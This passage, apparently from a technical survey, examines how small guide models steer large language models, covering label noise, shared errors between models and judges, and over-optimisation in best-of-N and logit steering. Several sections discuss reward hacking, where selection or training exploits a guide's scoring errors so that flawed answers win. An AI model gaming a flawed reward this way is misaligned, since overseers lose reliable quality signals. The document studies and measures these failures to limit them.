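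Language models can do some of the relabelling. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes a sample of 256 pairs of Reddit summaries, spread across topics. Three language models checked each pair's label, and the researchers reversed it only if all three judged it wrong. This guards against one model's mistakes but not against a bias all three share. If all three favour long summaries, for example, they will tend to approve labels that wrongly prefer the longer one.

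*RLTHF* (2025) reverses every label that a trained model contradicts, which was 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in another. DPO gave better results with the altered labels than with the originals on both datasets. This is encouraging for scattered errors, but if the model has learned a bias, the same procedure would reverse the labels that contradict that bias.

### Whether a weak model's mistakes do more harm

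When a weak model supplies the labels, its mistakes usually have some pattern. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, patterned mistakes could distort the learned preference more than random ones at the same error rate. They flipped 10–40% of the labels, either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference, and measured the angle between the learned preference and the true one. With corrected labels, the average angle was 0.15 in both cases. With ordinary DPO, it was 0.38 for random flips and 0.59 for patterned ones. Robust DPO brought the learned preference closer to the right strength but left both angles unchanged.

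Experiments with reinforcement learning, the other common way to tune a guide, gave similar results but also showed that some consistent errors do less harm than others. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained two models with a program that checked their answers, and introduced errors into the checks. Learning slowed but final performance stayed about the same when the errors were random or when the program consistently rejected correct answers of a certain kind. When the program consistently accepted certain wrong answers, progress stalled or performance collapsed. If some good answers go unrewarded, a model can find others, but if a bad answer is rewarded, the model learns to produce more like it. Unfortunately, wrongly accepting answers was the most common mistake of the weak judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

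More optimistic results mostly come from milder noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped rewards on coding tasks, sometimes applying the same flip to a whole group of attempts. It redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so no error lasted long enough for the model to learn it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, attributes the apparent conflict with more pessimistic findings to the difference between random flips and wrong labels that depend on the model's own errors.

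A pattern in the label errors isn't always worse than random noise, however. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases in which the weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better when it can't represent the supervisors' largest mistake, because it filters that mistake out. Almost any language model can easily represent a bias towards length or a confident tone, so a small guide will probably learn it, but the guide may not learn a mistake that depends on some quirk of the judge.

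## Measuring whether the small and large model share errors

A guide that has learned some errors from its labels can still help if the target doesn't make the same errors, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the two models share them. Suppose a target answers 900 of 1,000 two-choice questions correctly and a guide answers 800 correctly. The guide is right on about 80 of the target's 100 mistakes if their errors are independent, but on none if it also misses every question the target misses.

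| | Independent errors | Fully overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 800 |
| Only the target right | 180 | 100 |
| Only the guide right | 80 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 100 |

Always following the independent guide would correct 80 of the target's wrong answers but replace 180 of its right answers with wrong ones. A better rule weighs each answer by its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that it is right, and chooses the answer with the larger weight when the two models disagree. The target's weight is 2.2 and the guide's is 1.4. If the target had the same confidence in every answer, the rule would always choose the target's answer, and even an independent guide would change nothing.

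The guide becomes useful because the target's confidence varies. Say the target is 97.5% sure on 800 of the questions (a weight of 3.7) and 60% sure on the other 200 (a weight of 0.4), and that it is right as often as its confidence implies. It still gets 900 right, but 80 of its 100 mistakes are now among the 200 unsure answers. A guide with a weight of 1.4 decides those 200 questions and none of the others. Here are three guides that all get 800 of the 1,000 questions right:

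| Guide | Right on the 200 unsure questions | Repaired | Spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 160 | 64 | 24 | 940 |
| Finds the same questions hard | 120 | 48 | 48 | 900 |
| Fully overlapping errors | 107 | 0 | 13 | 887 |

The middle guide is right on 85% of the questions the target finds easy but only 60% of those it finds hard, so it repairs exactly as many answers as it spoils. (The last row assumes that the guide's 100 extra mistakes fall evenly on the questions the target gets right.)

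In logit addition, the guide can change the target's favoured answer only when its adjustment toward the other answer is larger than the gap between the target's log-probabilities for the two. Whether steering helps therefore depends on the guide's accuracy on questions where this gap is small. The guide's average benchmark score is a poor substitute for that accuracy, since the target may already answer most of the benchmark correctly.

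Adding the weights also assumes that the two models' errors are independent. When the target is 60% sure and the guide agrees, the weights sum to 1.8, which corresponds to 86% confidence. If the errors overlap fully, the models agree on 187 of the 200 unsure questions but are right on only 107 of those (57%), so steering makes the target more confident in its existing mistakes.

The guide can't correct the target's confident mistakes unless it steers very strongly, and there may be many of them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured confidence by how often a model repeated its answer over 50 attempts. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of attempts for 77% of the questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. GPT-4.1 is an old model now, but a smaller model from the same family was less overconfident and slightly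 more accurate, so a larger target's confidence isn't necessarily a more reliable sign of when it needs correcting.

### Error consistency and CAPA

Two accurate models agree often even if their errors have nothing to do with each other, because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this when they compared image classifiers with people. Their measure, error consistency, is:

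κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. In the example, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the errors are independent, c_obs is also 0.74, so κ is 0. If they overlap as much as possible, c_obs is 0.90, so κ is 0.16 / 0.26, or about 0.62.

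The second score is below 1 because the guide makes 100 mistakes that the target doesn't. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a difference in accuracy caps the measure. For this pair, 0.62 means that the guide makes every mistake the target makes. For two equally accurate models, the same score would mean that one had in effect copied 62% of its results from the other and produced the rest independently. A guide is usually less accurate than its target, so κ can be modest even when the overlap is serious. Even a κ well below the cap isn't reassuring by itself, since the guide above that finds the same questions hard is useless to this target despite a κ of only 0.12.

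Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two other weaknesses. Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they are different answers, and it ignores how sure each model was. Their replacement, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the formula but redefines both terms for multiple-choice questions:

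c_obs = the average over questions of Σ_i p₁(i) · p₂(i)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · the average over questions of 1 / (number of options − 1)

p₁(i) and p₂(i) are the probabilities that the two models give to option i, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If one model gives two options 70% and 30% and the other gives them 60% and 40%, that chance is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. The last factor in c_exp assumes that an independent model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options.

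When there are two options and both models are certain of every answer, CAPA equals error consistency, so the example again gives 0 and 0.62. CAPA can look odd when the models are uncertain. For example, two identical models that assign 70% probability to the correct option on every two-way question have a CAPA of 0, because answers sampled from them would agree no more often than chance. It therefore makes sense to report the two-by-two counts alongside CAPA.

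### What similarity does to judging, training and selection

Goel and colleagues used CAPA in three experiments. In one, nine language models graded 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, graded 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

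The training experiment repeated the weak-to-strong setup with four supervisors of 1–3B parameters and three students of 7–9B, on 15 language tasks. Students gained more when their errors were less similar to their supervisors' errors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy, so that difference explains much of the raw correlation. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, and their supervisors averaged 79.2%. A student with all the knowledge of both the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels would have scored 89.2%, three points above the usual ceiling. The small models therefore had something a good guide needs, which is some correct answers that the large models lacked even after training on correct labels.

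To test whether errors become more similar as models become more capable, one study compared 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. It sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar errors. If this trend continues, it will get harder to find a guide whose errors differ from those of a strong target.

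These experiments show only correlations, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing its ability. They also cover judging and training, which differ slightly from what a guide does when it picks among drafts. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) come closer to that case in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, using some as solvers that wrote answers and some as verifiers that accepted or rejected them. Their measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy.

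Two verifiers with the same accuracy can improve a solver by different amounts. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time. A strict verifier accepts 70% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, while a lenient verifier accepts all of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. Both judge 82% of answers correctly, but sampling until the verifier accepts an answer gives 100% accuracy with the strict verifier and 77% with the lenient one. A verifier that shares the solver's errors is like the lenient one because it accepts wrong answers that the solver produces.

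Lu and colleagues found that gains shrank as the solver's and verifier's answers became more alike, and that verifiers helped most when they came from a different model family. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. This is a drawback for ordinary logit addition, which usually uses a guide from the target's own family, but not for selection or byte-level steering.

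### Where the overlap comes from

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured overlap on a larger scale. They compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job. When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. On Hugging Face the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but also between accurate models with different makers and architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly stated connection between them.

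They also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because it marked correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A small guide scoring a large target is normally judging a stronger model. In the 1,000-question example, a guide with independent errors would give the target 740 marks instead of 900. A guide with fully overlapping errors would give it 900, the true score, while marking 100 wrong answers right and 100 right answers wrong, so a judge that gets the total right can still be a terrible guide.

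Two unrelated models will both tend to fail on hard questions, so these overlaps may not mean that models reach their answers in similar ways. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. The excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

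But the difficulty estimates come from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors appeared unrelated, because the analysis treated every shared mistake as evidence that the question was hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They conclude that the HELM data can't show whether models' errors are related beyond the effect of question difficulty, but that the more varied Hugging Face models do group by developer.

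The cause of shared errors matters less for steering than for that debate. If the guide and the target make the same errors only because the same questions are hard for both, their errors are independent once difficulty is taken into account, but the guide still can't improve the target. The cause does affect what to do next. If the shared errors come from shared training, a guide with different training may help. If the questions are hard for every model, changing the guide probably won't help, and the developer needs better labels on those questions.

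### Nine judges, about two votes

An obvious remedy is to use several guides and hope that their errors cancel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this hope on nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is:

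effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which was 0.391. Nine judges were therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never take the total past 1 / 0.391, about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges were independent. Better ways of combining the votes barely helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

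Some of these items are ambiguous, so an "error" may only be a minority reading. Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the result, since the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also ran the judges on RewardBench, a set of paired answers with a known better one, which is closer to a guide's work. The panel was worth 1.99 votes on that set and scored 92.7%, while the best single judge scored 95.5%.

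Small models show the same pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities and found that different models' errors on the same item had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.69 after removing a general trend with the size of the number. Adding up the log-ratios of several such guides would mostly increase the guidance strength and contribute little new information. (Choosing among several supervisors for training is a different problem.)

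### Errors that agreement hides

Suppose a developer sends every question on which the guide and target disagree to a person. This catches a mistake only if one of the models avoids it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of cases in which both models are wrong:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With the example's error rates of 10% and 20%, this is 0.02 + 0.12ρ. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of 15 open models by asking each whether false claims were true, and the average ρ between their text answers was about 0.25. At that correlation, the guide in the example would be right on 50 of the target's 100 mistakes. Disagreement would expose those 50 and hide the rest.

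The models' verdicts alone can't reveal every shared error, because when both models accept a claim, their verdicts are the same whether the claim is true or false. Without labels, a developer can detect only self-contradiction. Gorbett and colleagues test for this by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The rate at which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for shared error, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor.

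The floor misses what the researchers call shared flips, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three datasets, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, 8–37% of the verdicts that two models agreed on were false, but the floor could certify only 2–11%. It would certify nothing for a log-ratio guide, which gives each answer a single score and always prefers one of the two. The guide's verdicts therefore never contradict each other, and every error it shares with the target is a flip.

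They also trained a detector on the models' internal activations to pick out shared errors among the claims both models accepted. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it rated the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on and 64% of the time on new kinds, compared with 50% for guessing. Using both models' activations worked no better than using the better one's alone. A simpler classifier, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, reached 90% on familiar data. Detecting shared errors therefore seems to need labels from the target task, and a developer who has those labels can measure the overlap directly.

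Choosing a guide from another family doesn't solve the problem either. In the same experiments, pairing models across families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one way of reading the activations, but both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% within families. With the other way of reading them, the cross-family figure was slightly higher. The rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. Lu and colleagues found gains across families, so another family is a sensible place to look for a guide, but the developer still has to measure the particular pair.

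Even models of different kinds may make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three recent language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no text. For Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded criteria, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. The figures for a second classifier were 86.5% and 47.9%. Human raters had disagreed with each other about most of Jev's confident errors, so some of the labels that mark them as errors are debatable.

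They then let each classifier keep its confident verdicts and pass the uncertain ones to a language model, which resembles the log-odds rule at the start of this section. Even with thresholds chosen using the correct labels, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Passing on only the uncertain cases saved money, but the language model was too rarely right where the classifier was wrong to improve accuracy much.

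### A procedure for one guide and one target

1. **Sample.** Draw about 1,000 prompts at random from the work the target will do, leaving out any that the guide trained on. Have the target write two answers to each. Record which answer the target gives the higher probability, by how much, and which answer has the higher log-ratio. Don't substitute the tuned small model's own answers, since they may contain errors that the log-ratio cancels.

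2. **Get gold labels.** Have people choose the better answer without seeing either model's preference, or run a reliable automatic check, and drop the ties. Agreement among other models is not enough. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring sessions. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.76–0.78 with one another but only 0.52–0.60 with the human consensus. Errors in the labels can also look like shared errors, so recheck the items on which both models contradict the label, along with an equal number of others.

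3. **Fill in the two-by-two table.** Count the items on which both are right, only the target is right, only the guide is right, and neither is. Then make a separate table for the close calls, where the target's lead is small. If the guide alone is right no more often there than the target alone, following it on those items gains nothing.

4. **Compute agreement beyond chance.** Report error consistency together with the highest value the two accuracies allow. Estimate the uncertainty by redrawing the items at random, with repeats, and recalculating several thousand times. Klein and colleagues found that with 400 items the 95% interval can still span about 0.2. The number of target mistakes matters more than the number of prompts. If the target makes 100 mistakes and the guide is right on half of them, the margin of error on that half is about 10 percentage points. Splitting the items by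 difficulty, as judged by people or by a varied set of other models, helps to show whether a different guide would do better.

5. **Repeat the measurement on steered answers.** Steering changes which answers the target produces, and it favours those that the guide overrates. Suppose 2% of the target's drafts contain a flaw that the guide mistakes for quality. If the guide picks the best of 16 drafts, at least one will have the flaw 28% of the time, and the guide will tend to choose it. A sample of ordinary answers would hardly show the problem. Averaging several guides doesn't remove it if they all like the flaw, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. The new sample needs its own gold labels, and so does each later one, after any change of guide, target or guidance strength. The guide's own scores can't replace them, because selection raises those scores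 whether or not the answers improve.

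## Setting how strongly and how often the small model intervenes

A guide that repairs more answers than it spoils can still do harm if the developer follows it too far. Three settings control how far the output follows the guide: the number of drafts N in best-of-N, the guidance strength λ in logit addition, and the share of tokens at which the guide acts. Raising any of them passes on more of what the guide learned, including its errors. (Chunk search has settings of its own, but the number of candidates per round works much like N.)

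### What more drafts can gain

In the simplest case, quality and the guide's score are jointly normal across the target's drafts for a prompt, with correlation ρ. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, then:

quality = ρ · score + remainder

The remainder averages zero whatever the score is. Best-of-N picks the draft with the highest score. On average that score is e_N, the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This gives:

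expected gain in quality = ρ · e_N

| Drafts (N) | e_N | Gain at ρ = 0.4 | KL divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.71 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.94 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.13 | 4.55 |

The last column is log N − (N − 1)/N, the standard formula for how far best-of-N moves from the target. Each fourfold increase in drafts takes four times as much compute and gains less than the one before. A better guide can help more than extra drafts. At ρ = 0.8, four drafts gain 0.82, which is more than 16 drafts gain at ρ = 0.4.

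The formula needs the correlation between the guide's scores and quality among drafts for the same prompt. If a guide gives high scores to every answer on easy prompts, its scores can correlate well with quality over a whole benchmark and still be useless for choosing between drafts. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites an audit of 5,000 prompts by Landesberg (2026), in which the overall correlation badly overstated how well a judge chose among four answers.

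The winner's score also overstates the gain in quality. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent normal error, large enough to make ρ = 0.4. With 16 drafts, the winner's score is 4.4 standard deviations of quality above average, but its quality is only 0.71 standard deviations above average. For any N, the gain in quality is ρ², or 16%, of the gain in score.

In this model, extra drafts never lower expected quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves the related result that a guide which ranks every answer correctly is optimal for best-of-N. If quality falls in practice as drafts are added, the fall must therefore involve errors that the simple model leaves out.

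### Why quality can fall

Suppose, as in the last section, that 2% of the target's drafts contain a flaw that the guide wrongly scores as quality, adding a huge and erratic amount to the score. If any drafts have the flaw, one of them is selected, and which one is unrelated to quality. Among the other drafts, ρ is still 0.4. The table gives the expected gain in quality.

| Drafts (N) | No flaw | Flawed drafts are average | Flawed drafts are worse by 1 |
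|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.26 | −0.47 |
| 256 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.99 |

If flawed drafts are on average as good as the rest, the gain peaks at about 14 drafts and then shrinks to nothing. If they are worse by one standard deviation, the gain peaks at about seven drafts, and with 64 drafts the answers are worse than those the target gives without guidance.

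The case of average flawed drafts resembles a heavy-tailed error, which occasionally takes an extreme value. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed accepting only answers that score above a threshold and raising that threshold without limit, assuming that the error is independent of quality. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, very high scores almost always come from extreme errors, and average quality falls back to where it started. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising.

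Limiting the divergence from the target doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails. Suppose one draft in a million scores 10,000. Making it appear once in a thousand answers raises the average score by about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed score, the average can be arbitrarily high even when the divergence is arbitrarily small.

In practice, they found little sign of heavy tails in the scores from two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights. The 7B model's scores for text from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores and found none large enough to matter. They could not search every possible string, and other reward models may differ.

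This suggests that the usual cause is an error that depends on quality, as in the last column of the table. Such an error doesn't need to favour bad answers overall. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the errors average zero at every level of quality, but are large for answers of about average quality and absent for the rest. The highest scores then go to average answers, so a longer search never reaches the best ones.

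### Experiments with imperfect scores

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the classic experiment on over-optimisation in 2022. A fixed gold reward model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised harder against a small model, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. The normal formula predicts the rise, because e_N and the square root of the divergence both grow roughly as √log N, but it doesn't predict the fall.

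*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with newer models and measured how the best result depends on the amount of preference data. A 70B gold model labelled M pairs of answers, with M up to 300,000, and guides of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B learned from them. Each guide then chose among N drafts for each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. The highest gold reward over all values of N grew roughly as √log M, which increases by a factor of only 1.4 when M goes from 600 to 300,000. The same pattern held, slightly less cleanly, when the labels were drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 34% of them. For the smallest guide, log M fitted about as well as √log M, so the exact form is uncertain.

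They also prove an upper limit for a simplified model in which rewards are independent and normal:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward, K is the KL divergence from the target, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the second term, further search can't raise the limit, because the guide's data contain too little information. K is about log N − 1 for best-of-N, so the useful number of drafts grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. Nobody can measure p directly, so a developer can't use the formula to choose N, but it shows that the search should be short when the guide is trained on little data.

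Random label noise can also make performance peak at fewer drafts. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Dubois and colleagues found in 2023 that with 25% label noise, best-of-N got worse beyond 16 drafts.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) as showing that, as the guide's influence grows, quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. The pattern depends on how the guide's errors relate to quality among the highest-scoring drafts, so a developer has to measure it. A survey of the same work, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, which is too strong as a general rule.

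### Making the search less greedy

A smaller N also limits the damage, because best-of-N multiplies any answer's probability by at most N. A flaw in 0.1% of drafts can appear in at most 1.6% of answers when the guide chooses from 16 drafts. Filtering drafts for safety before the choice gives only limited protection. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies filters that wrongly accept some unsafe drafts, which can then win through errors in the guide's score.

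If N is very small, however, there may be no good draft to choose. If each draft is good with probability q, about log(1/δ)/q drafts keep the chance of finding no good one at or below δ. With q = 10% and δ = 5%, that is 30 drafts. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) uses a formula of this kind to guarantee a near-optimal result, but only for a reward that the program can evaluate correctly.

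Soft best-of-N keeps N the same but, instead of always taking the top draft, picks each draft with probability proportional to exp(b · score), where b controls how strongly it favours high scores. With b = 2, drafts scoring 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 have chances of 67%, 24% and 9%. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested four values of b on robot-control models with 75 candidates. No single value was best for both task completion and safety under every type of scoring error, and the paper describes the benefit as modest.

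The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual drafts, which it treats as suspect, without retraining the reward model. The paper also describes an earlier "pessimistic" rule that is provably optimal if the reward model's average squared error is small on the target's ordinary answers, a condition that is hard for a small guide to meet. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf and colleagues for choosing the search strength, and Best-of-Tails, which becomes more or less cautious depending on how the highest scores are distributed.

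Averaging several judges is simpler, but correlated errors make a panel equivalent to fewer independent judges than it has members. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* bounds the expected loss from choosing the wrong draft at 2√(2v · log N), where v is the variance of one judge's error divided by the panel's effective number of independent judges. Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.67 independent judges, so averaging them shrinks the bound by 23% at every N. At that correlation, a panel of any size would shrink it by at most 29%.

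The measured benefit was also small. The researchers used five judges to choose among up to 32 answers to school arithmetic problems. Averaging the judges' scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No more complex way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average on quality. The model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the result may not hold for a capable target model.

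### The two ends of guidance strength

With λ = 0, the guide has no effect on the target. As λ grows, the target's own probabilities count for less, until the output depends only on which token gained most from tuning. That token may not be the one the tuned small model rates most likely. Suppose tuning lowers the small model's probability for token A from 70% to 60% and raises its probability for token B from 30% to 40%. A is still more likely under the tuned model, but a very large λ always produces B. If the target gives A and B the same 70% and 30% as the untuned small model, B overtakes A when λ reaches about 1.9.

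Multiplying the log-ratio by the strength λ has the same effect on whole answers as changing β, the penalty used to tune the guide, to β/λ. For example, applying a guide tuned with β = 0.1 at λ = 2 targets the result of a penalty of 0.05. When λ is above 1, the developer pushes the large model further than tuning moved the small one, into answers on which nobody has checked the guide.

*ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 strengths, from 0.1 to 1.5, for steering a frozen 32B model that reads both images and text. The steering used two versions of a 7B model, from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Any strength from 0.1 to 1.0 could bring a noticeable improvement. As the strength approached 1.5, accuracy moved towards that of the small tuned model alone. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems with images, with VL-Rethinker-7B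 as the guide.

| Model | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| 7B guide alone | 32.3% | 54.2% |
| 32B target alone | 38.4% | 53.8% |
| Steered, λ = 0.5 (the default) | 39.2% | 55.1% |
| Steered, best λ | 40.3% | 57.2% |
| 32B model tuned directly | 40.5% | 56.9% |

Changing λ from the default to the best value raised accuracy by more than adding steering at the default did. But Xiao and colleagues chose the best value using the test questions, which inflates its measured accuracy. The sweep supports starting below 1, though the right value for another pair of models may differ because the scale of its log-ratio is unknown.

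The default strength did not improve every score. On MMMU, which relies heavily on knowledge, all three 7B guides lowered the 32B target's score from 67.5% to 67.1%, a negligible change. With a 72B target, VL-Rethinker-7B improved scores on all five benchmarks, but another guide, OpenVLThinker-7B, lowered the MathVision score from 38.1% to 36.2%. On a separate test of spatial reasoning, steering a 7B target with a 2B pair raised overall accuracy from 62.7% to 66.3% but lowered the score for spatial relations from 80.0% to 77.2%. A setting can therefore raise the overall average even when it is too strong for some tasks.

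Steering can also make the target's answers less varied. The steered 32B model did better than the unsteered one with a single attempt at each problem, but the unsteered model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. A developer who combines logit addition with best-of-N should therefore tune λ and N together.

### Guiding only when the guide is confident

A guide can also act on some tokens and leave the rest to the target. The support gate described earlier leaves the target to handle tokens to which both small models assign negligible probability. Two newer methods instead test whether the guide is confident or whether the target is uncertain.

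In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a guide with only 4 million weights, taken from an earlier method called MARA. The guide is a single classifier rather than a pair of tuned and untuned models. It reads the target model's internal state and accepts or rejects the proposed token. If it rejects the token, the target proposes its next most likely one. MARA checks every token, but on most of them the guide gave accepting and rejecting nearly equal probability.

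Their method, TUSA, computes two numbers for each token:

- **Confidence** is log 2 minus the entropy of the guide's accept-or-reject probabilities. It is 0 for a 50–50 split and about 0.69 for complete certainty.
- **Rarity** runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for tokens that appear in fewer documents of a large text collection.

The guide acts if:

confidence × rarity ≥ a × (average of this product over the previous ten tokens)

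Suppose the developer sets a to 0.5 and the recent average is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.05. If the guide gives its preferred option a 90% probability, its confidence is 0.37. For a token with rarity 0.8, the product of confidence and rarity is 0.29, which is above the threshold, so the guide intervenes. For a common word with rarity 0.1, the product is only 0.037, so the guide leaves the target's choice unchanged. If the guide's probability is only 55%, its confidence falls to 0.005 and it doesn't intervene on either token.

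Zhu and colleagues tested five target models with 3B to 8B parameters. At the settings they chose, the guide acted on 27% to 67% of tokens, depending on the target and the benchmark. The table compares TUSA with MARA, which uses the same guide on every token. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons TUSA won minus the percentage it lost, averaged over the five targets. To win overall, an answer had to be both more helpful and less harmful.

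| Benchmark | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Overall | Harmlessness, worst and best target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | +12.4 | +1.0 | +6.9 | −5.5 to +4.5 |
| BeaverTails | +14.1 | −5.9 | +4.2 | −19.6 to +12.6 |
| HarmfulQA | +8.4 | −1.3 | +3.4 | −7.2 to +11.1 |
| AlpacaEval | +4.4 | +5.3 | +4.9 | −3.0 to +14.0 |
| JustEval | +8.4 | +3.2 | +5.6 | −6.6 to +13.1 |

Skipping about half of the interventions improved the overall result on every benchmark, but most of the gain on the three safety benchmarks was in helpfulness. All three Mistral targets became more harmful on BeaverTails, by 10 to 20 points, so a developer who added the guide to prevent harm might reasonably keep applying it to every token. The gate may also miss some important words, such as "not" and "never", because common words have low rarity. Zhu and colleagues argue that high confidence can make up for low rarity.

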